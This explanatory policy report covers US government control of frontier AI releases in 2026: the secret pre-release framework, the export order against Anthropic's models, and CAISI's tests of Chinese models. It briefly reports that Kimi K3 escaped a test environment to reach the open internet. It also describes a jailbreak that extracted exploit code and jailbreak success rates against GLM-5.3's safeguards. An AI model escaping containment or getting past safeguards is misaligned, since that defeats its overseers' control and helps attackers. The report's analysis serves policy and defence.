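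The White House launched the clearinghouse, named GOLD EAGLE, on July 14, twelve days late. According to Protect Democracy, the announcement named no participating companies and gave no terms for taking part. The group also argues that information-sharing in GOLD EAGLE depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. Those protections were due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended them, and a senior official said at the launch that without them "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The Congressional Research Service adds that Treasury, which took on the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funding for it.

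The clearinghouse has no formal part in deciding when a model is released, and the order does not require anyone to consult its staff. They might know better than anyone how many serious flaws were still unpatched, which would help in judging whether to delay a release by a few weeks.

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the government's use of AI for national security. It directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. It also directs the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA, through its AI Security Center, to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service suggests this help could include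 joint testing and technical support.

The memorandum gives the Energy Department and the intelligence director work that the order does not, but no role in deciding which models are covered. It also places the NSA, whose director sets the threshold for hacking ability, in a group that is supposed to get these models into government use quickly. The NSA's two jobs may complement each other, since both require early access to a model and a good understanding of it. They could also conflict if a model was valuable to intelligence officers but too dangerous to release widely.

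### What outsiders know about the August framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. The next day, officials went through it with a larger group of companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, and told them the administration would not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings.

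They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source (the developer keeps the weights to itself), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Ramkumar's sources described a definition closer to the order's, in which coverage depends on how a model performs on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks. The difference matters because "national security risk" could include help with biological weapons, which a hacking benchmark would not detect. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part.

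Several officials from across the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a real constraint, because companies often use a new model internally before they sell it. The phrase could equally refer to government employees.

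Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The version tested would then be much like the one the public gets. But a developer a few weeks from launch has little time to fix a serious problem, and by then its own staff may have been using the model for months.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The press reports partly answer the first two questions but contain less about the third. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. Britain has a strong interest in the answer because its AI Security Institute also tests American models before release.

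### The dispute over secrecy

The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not classify the framework or require anyone to publish it. Asked about this in August, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that the reasons given for the secrecy were national security and the fact that the document was still evolving.

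There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. A realistic hacking test may contain flaws that nobody has patched, or techniques that the NSA uses against foreign targets. Publishing the tasks would also let developers train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean little. These reasons don't apply to a document explaining whom to contact and how officials will protect a company's model. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

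Secrecy also creates a practical problem for a voluntary scheme. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer their models because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to. Officials refused to publish the framework but told companies they would hold a public event to promote it.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. On October 30 the national cyber director's office replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the records, which lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI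 Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31 and a May 24 draft of the executive order. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

The government withheld the framework under three of the Act's exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged material such as internal advice. The classification claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless officials classified the document later or it quotes classified material. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, had argued that "final agency decisions like this are textbook public records". His argument is a reasonable answer to the exemption for internal advice, which mainly protects discussion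 before a decision, but it would not defeat a valid claim that the text is classified.

### Why open-weight models are exempt

The order makes no exception for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The August framework does exempt them, as several news organisations independently reported, including Politico in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework also specifies that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

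Supporters argue that open and closed models need different treatment. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) contends that the two have different life cycles and security properties, so putting both through the same checkpoint would create paperwork without equal protection. A voluntary American scheme could also do little about the strongest Chinese open models. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". An unnamed source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that.

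These arguments are much weaker for an unreleased American open model. Its developer can hand it to the government for a month as easily as OpenAI can. The test would also be more valuable, because nobody can recall the weights after publication. The last weeks before an open model's release are the best time for the government to find dangerous hacking skills before attackers have them.

The commercial effects are uncertain. Nolan reports that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since they would face fewer obstacles. But some developers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

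The administration may yet add open models. Officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering it, according to Mitchell. A week later, *WIRED* reported that a White House official expected this to happen within months, once open models matched Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), an account of that report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that officials feared that leaving open models without official recognition would discourage American companies from making them, but also feared that a test of up to 30 days would slow development.

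### Should the NSA judge models by its own standard?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. Choosing the trusted partners raises a similar problem, because without published criteria nobody can check whether an organisation deserved its early access.

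Government agencies often combine the two jobs, as the highway safety agency does with its crash tests. But a carmaker can read that agency's standards, repeat the test and dispute the result, whereas the NSA's threshold is secret. A developer will probably complain if the NSA wrongly designates its model as covered, but it has no reason to object if the NSA wrongly decides that a dangerous model is not covered. Outsiders may never learn of that second, more serious mistake.

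The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts.

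This would be a useful technical check that kept the benchmark secret. It would protect less against pressure from the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and is one of their major customers. The schedule is also tighter than the Federation suggests. If the assessors have to repeat the NSA's tests within the same 30 days, they may have time for only a few. They could instead review the benchmark in advance and then recheck a sample of models, especially those the NSA had decided not to cover.

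Under the simpler proposal on trusted partners, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria based on what an organisation does. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* illustrates the risk of having no criteria with a hypothetical example in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. Published criteria would not make favouritism impossible, but they would give a rejected bank or utility something to cite in a complaint. NIST could write them without revealing anything about how the NSA tests a model.

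## Can the US government stop a release without a licensing law?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, although no law required a licence to release AI. Two weeks later OpenAI held back a new model because officials asked it to. It is unclear whether the government could stop a release over a company's objections, because Anthropic complied and no court has ruled on the order.

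### How Anthropic lost and regained its models

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few organisations that defend important software. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against hacking requests. On June 12 the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the department threatened to prosecute. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

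Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

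The two sides described this discovery very differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model. He said Anthropic refused and "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and the company's.

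Anthropic did not mention such a request in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. The company warned that new frontier releases would essentially stop if the government applied this standard to every developer. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a fair and transparent process.

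Anthropic later tested its claim on other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but if it is right, a Chinese intelligence officer would have gained little from this jailbreak. The government's fear would be better founded if the jailbreak had given access to Fable's most advanced hacking skills, but Anthropic says it did not.

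On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, about 100 of them according to Quartz (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company may have needed to fix the problem. The ban on Fable continued. In the letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

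Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, computing power for testing and research, and staff to work alongside official testers.

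### OpenAI's limited release and the July reports

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick sent his second letter. Only about 20 companies could use it at first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. The request to limit access came after discussions with the White House offices for science and technology policy and for cyber policy, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Neither office has the legal power to stop a company from selling a model.

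OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect officials to approve customers individually. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI describes the arrangement more mildly, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It agreed to the limits as the best route to a wide release, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

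In mid-July CNBC reported that the White House would decide which organisations received new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had been choosing early users for their hacking-capable models through their own programmes. CNBC's unnamed sources said the companies would now need approval for their partner lists through GOLD EAGLE, the new clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC, "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

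"Scope" presumably includes who gets a model, so the official and CNBC's sources can't both be right. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* treats the new system as established, which is too strong for a report based on one or two unnamed people. Executive Order 14409 does not give the clearinghouse this role. The evidence from June is firmer. Lutnick's second letter had an annex naming the organisations that could use Mythos 5, so in that case a government department did choose the recipients.

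### How an export rule reaches users in the United States

The legal power behind the June 12 order belongs to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau's regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, a firm that gives a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in Seattle is treated as having exported it to India. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens or permanent residents.

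Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Such letters take effect at once, and the Commerce Department neither publishes them nor asks for comments beforehand. It had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreigner in the world.

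An order of this kind also creates work for the developer's American customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies build models into their internal software, which may send requests automatically. These companies might have to prevent foreign employees and contractors from triggering requests to a controlled model, even indirectly.

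Commerce's order did not forbid Americans to use Fable, so a developer that verified every user's citizenship or residency could have kept serving its American customers. These checks would be very hard to run for a consumer product with hundreds of millions of users, but easier for a model offered only to vetted organisations. If developers build such checks, export controls will be less effective at stopping a release in the United States.

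### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a regulation on the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which fits his stated fear but does not obviously justify cutting off a law firm in Canada. The second is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

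Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned both grounds on June 18. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick for the evidence of a military intelligence risk. They also asked whether he had followed the Act's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public, and whether the department had tested every comparable model against the same standard.

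A more basic difficulty is that Fable's users never receive the model itself. They send questions and get answers, while the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud providers. The bureau had said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

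Commerce has some plausible replies. Rozenshtein notes that the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. Working attack code that Fable wrote for a foreign user might therefore count as technology, even if access to Fable does not. Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train its own. A foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities this way without obtaining its weights.

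Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives good reasons to doubt both replies. Lutnick restricted the models themselves rather than particular outputs, and he did not identify the controlled items that the models' answers would help someone build. The distillation argument is also doubtful because the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though programmers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code. The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein had found it plausible, but he wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

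Using a different law might not have helped. The Treasury Department already uses emergency sanctions powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred the president from using those powers against "informational materials", and an AI model's answers may qualify.

### Does this amount to licensing?

Some commentators concluded by the end of June that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. Lee (2026) argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the limits on GPT-5.6 showed the government was not just singling out Anthropic. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June executive order an involuntary approval regime labeled as voluntary. The Center for American Progress accepted that no single step created such a system, but argued that the steps together did, because the Anthropic order was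 an implicit threat to every other developer.

The threat is credible. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic turned down a request and lost both models. When OpenAI received its own request two weeks later, it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it more than waiting. A frontier model is ahead of its rivals for only a few months, so even a three-week ban takes up a good part of the time when it is most valuable. A company could win in court a year later and still have lost most of the benefit of releasing its model on time.

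Licensing laws normally apply to everyone in advance, though, and a company that releases a product without permission breaks the law. OpenAI would not have broken any law by launching GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26. To stop the launch, Commerce would have had to send another letter, on doubtful legal authority, and risk a lawsuit. Rozenshtein also mentions reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills, which a true licensing system would have covered.

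The White House's denial is therefore correct about the law but misleading about practice. OpenAI made the final decision on GPT-5.6, as the official said, but only after the government asked for something the company did not want. The denial also does not fit Anthropic's case, since the company legally needed a licence to serve foreign users of Fable from June 12 to June 30. The government has shown that it can recall a model, at least temporarily, and it can use the possibility of another recall to influence releases that no law requires it to approve.

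Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that informal government control can suit the leading developers, because they have access to the White House that smaller competitors lack. It adds that a developer and the government could keep a powerful model among "trusted partners" indefinitely, since the June order sets no date for general release. Outsiders would have little chance to object.

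### What courts have decided

| Legal question | Why it matters | Has a court answered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can officials require permission for a release without a statute? | Executive Order 14409 invokes no statute that would allow this | No; the government denies requiring permission |
| Do export controls cover remote use of a model? | The June 12 order depended on it | No; the customer who sued dropped the case |
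| Is blocking a model an unlawful restraint on speech? | The First Amendment could limit even a licensing statute | Not for AI models |
| Can officials use security powers to punish a developer's criticism? | A company could challenge an order as retaliation | Yes, a district court ruled against the government in a dispute over federal contracts |

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the export order on June 23. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and that Fable was protected informational material. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm.

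The government also changed its export rules during earlier lawsuits over software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), federal appeals judges held that licensing the export of encryption code violated the First Amendment. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2023), a case in the Western District of Texas about files for 3-D printed guns, the government argued that the case was moot because the State Department no longer regulated those exports. An agency can impose a control, get the changes it wants, and lift the control before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

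If a case did reach judgment, the developer could rely on the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political significance. Control over the release of leading AI models would probably qualify. Since 2024, courts have also had to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency's reading. Both points would weaken Commerce's case, given its past statements about cloud software.

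The government would have advantages too. Judges tend to be reluctant to overrule it on national security, and the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. So a developer would have to show that Commerce had acted entirely outside its powers or had violated the Constitution.

The constitutional argument concerns prior restraint, which means stopping speech before anyone can hear or read it, and courts are very reluctant to allow it. But it is unclear how far a model counts as speech. Programmers write source code partly to express ideas to each other, which helps explain the *Bernstein* opinion. Weights have a weaker claim to protection because they come out of an automated training process and nobody can read them. Still, the First Amendment probably protects much of what people write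 with a model's help, and blocking the model makes that writing harder.

Even if the First Amendment applies, it might not rule out licensing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court accepted that a state could review films before release, but only if officials decided quickly and a court could promptly review any ban. Congress could write similar protections into an AI law. The June 12 order had no deadline for a decision and no published standard.

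Anthropic won a related case on August 27. In February it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump then told agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The judge ruled in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She also found that officials had denied Anthropic a fair hearing beforehand and exceeded their authority under the procurement statute. Their only written rationale was a four-page memo, which they produced after two of the three actions it was meant to justify.

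The ruling suggests that a developer could defeat a security order by showing that officials wanted to punish it, although the ruling did not concern export controls and left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. Hegseth may have helped a future challenger by publicly celebrating the June 12 order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. Commerce would have a better defence than the Pentagon, because it acted on a technical report and lifted the controls after Anthropic made changes.

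A company challenging the government might find it harder to get a quick court order than to win the case. In April an appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's label of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk while litigation continued. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference in military procurement during a conflict.

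### Is it better to act case by case?

The main argument for acting case by case is speed. An attacker can use a serious jailbreak within hours of learning about it, while a regulation may take months to write. Officials also could not have written a sensible rule about Mythos-level hacking before they knew that models could do it. According to Just Security's analysis of the export order, Commerce may have been able to issue only one-off directives without broader safety regulations. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the system, says that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos.

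Speed explains only part of what happened in June, because officials had known about GPT-5.6 for a month before they limited its release. That was long enough to tell OpenAI what worried them and what would satisfy them. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks earlier and so had not prepared or hired the experts they needed. PYMNTS quotes him calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models. Known criteria would also have made the response faster, because Anthropic could have immediately started on the changes needed to get the order lifted.

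Critics also worry about what officials might ask for in return for allowing a release. The James Madison Institute argues that a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which could eventually include limits on what a model may say. The Center for American Progress likewise imagines secret demands about political content. These examples are hypothetical, but the government does have bargaining power. Anthropic promised it more access and resources while the company's best models were off the market. Those promises may well improve safety, and some extended work Anthropic was already doing, but a company in that position would find it hard to refuse a less reasonable request.

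Commerce could answer some of this criticism without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau put models of concern in a temporary category of its public control list, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Companies would know before a launch whether they were likely to need a licence, and customers could plan accordingly. The bureau would still have to persuade a court that remote use of a model is an export.

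## What has the Commerce Department's testing centre done?

By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, but it has published only a handful. Since its reorganisation in June 2025, its public assessments have covered Chinese models, with American ones for comparison. In June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing. It was publishing again by mid-July, and its director resigned that month.

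### How CAISI works

CAISI is part of NIST and cannot demand access to a model, fine a developer or delay a release. In a March overview, NIST (2026) listed five areas of work for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging the use of American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, securing American AI in use, and protecting it from adversaries. Testing for dangerous capabilities fits under the security goals, but the centre has to divide its staff between that testing and work closer to trade promotion.

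The centre's budget of about $10 million a year is small for these tasks. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI therefore relies on experts from other agencies, especially for weapons and classified work.

The centre gets unreleased American models through voluntary agreements with their developers. It needs no agreement to test Chinese open-weight models, because staff can download the weights and run them on rented computers. Those tests also involve no company secrets that staff must protect, which probably helps explain why the public sees the results for Chinese models but not for unreleased American ones.

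Much of CAISI's other work is on methods. NIST lists a paper on the statistics of model evaluations, a review of how organisations monitor AI after release, and advice on handling incidents during training and testing. A draft guide to measuring uplift is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate models before federal offices buy them. This could give developers that want government customers a commercial reason to avoid a bad result.

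### What the DeepSeek tests measured

CAISI published its first evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with leading American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the DeepSeek models did significantly worse on both performance and cost.

A more recent model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did better. CAISI (2026) tested it in April on nine benchmarks in five subjects and published the results on May 1. Staff ran the model on rented processors with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and repeated one of the company's published tests to check their setup. For tasks that require a series of actions, they gave every model the same supporting software and a fixed budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The table shows the results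 for seven of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix bugs in real software | 81% | 74% |
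| FrontierScience | Solve olympiad and doctoral-level science problems | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 100% | 97% |

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The centre chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not select them to make DeepSeek look weak. Two of the three benchmarks on which the model did worst, PortBench and the ARC puzzles, are not public. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known tests, or the model may lack skills that the unfamiliar ones require. Either way, a government that relied on DeepSeek's report would have overestimated the model.

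CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit the results and converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task and should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

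CAISI's combined score weights all five subjects equally, so the single hacking benchmark counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. DeepSeek was nearly level in mathematics and far behind in hacking, so giving mathematics more weight would have made the eight-month lag look shorter. The hacking score is also less certain than the others, because CAISI inferred it from a subset of the challenges. The scores don't show what a patient attacker could do with a larger token budget. The comparison covers only publicly released models, so it reveals little about the gap between the best models inside each country's laboratories.

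The cost comparison was more favourable to DeepSeek. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

On July 23, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published preliminary results from their joint test of the model. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27, so defenders had a few days' notice before anyone could download them. The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models they used for comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in the test.

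One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets credit for each stage it reaches on the way to a working attack. According to NIST, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

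The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so six and seven times.

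Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. With one success in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval extends from below 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is better evidence of the gap because it also uses information from the failed attempts. The network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had built in. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems if someone directed it and gave it a way in.

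Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited which tests the institutes could run. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench, while their estimates for the other models use more tasks and cover a wider range of skills.

### The latest assessments of Chinese models

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16. CAISI finished testing it on July 8 and published its assessment on July 17. The weights had been public for a month by then, so the assessment could warn defenders but not influence the release. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, but closer in hacking skill to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. General ability can therefore be a poor guide to how soon a dangerous skill will spread.

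GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison. The model seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks and attempts to hijack it with hidden instructions, but people who run it themselves can get around its safeguards.

The latest published assessment, dated September 17, covers the next version, GLM-5.3. CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). In Anthropic's own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this contrast, but CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 would help write attacks.

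Britain's AI Security Institute has separately tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with its own hacking tasks and simulated networks. Other governments can use these results to check the American findings without relying on CAISI's choice of benchmarks.

### The order to stop publishing

On June 9, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out Trump's order. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources.

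The *Journal* linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a reasonable ground for withholding some results, because a report on which free model writes the best attacks would help attackers as well as defenders. But CAISI mostly publishes scores, and a capable attacker can download the same models and test them. The dispute over who should do the testing may also have contributed. Cairncross had proposed a rival evaluation centre, and people familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

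Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help outside researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would leave room to keep sensitive results secret.

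Publication resumed on July 17 with the GLM-5.2 assessment, 38 days after the *Journal*'s report. It is unclear whether officials withdrew the instruction or made exceptions to it. Every model assessment on NIST's list since then is of a Chinese model. The list also includes a joint pre-release test by the American and British institutes from before Trump took office, so earlier officials were willing to publish at least some pre-release tests.

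Representative Ro Khanna complained about a narrower gap in an August 13 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He cited a report that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under the administration's AI Action Plan it was supposed to study both and publish evaluations as appropriate. Khanna asked whether CAISI would test future models for propaganda and censorship. He also asked how Commerce would prevent more incidents like one in August, when Kimi K3 escaped an outside group's test environment and reached the open internet.

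The June instruction cannot fully explain the gap Khanna described. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published five weeks before the *Journal*'s story, contained no results on propaganda or censorship. The centre may have stopped these tests or kept the results private.

### Leadership changes in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. It replaced him before he had finished joining. The department announced that the next director would be Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

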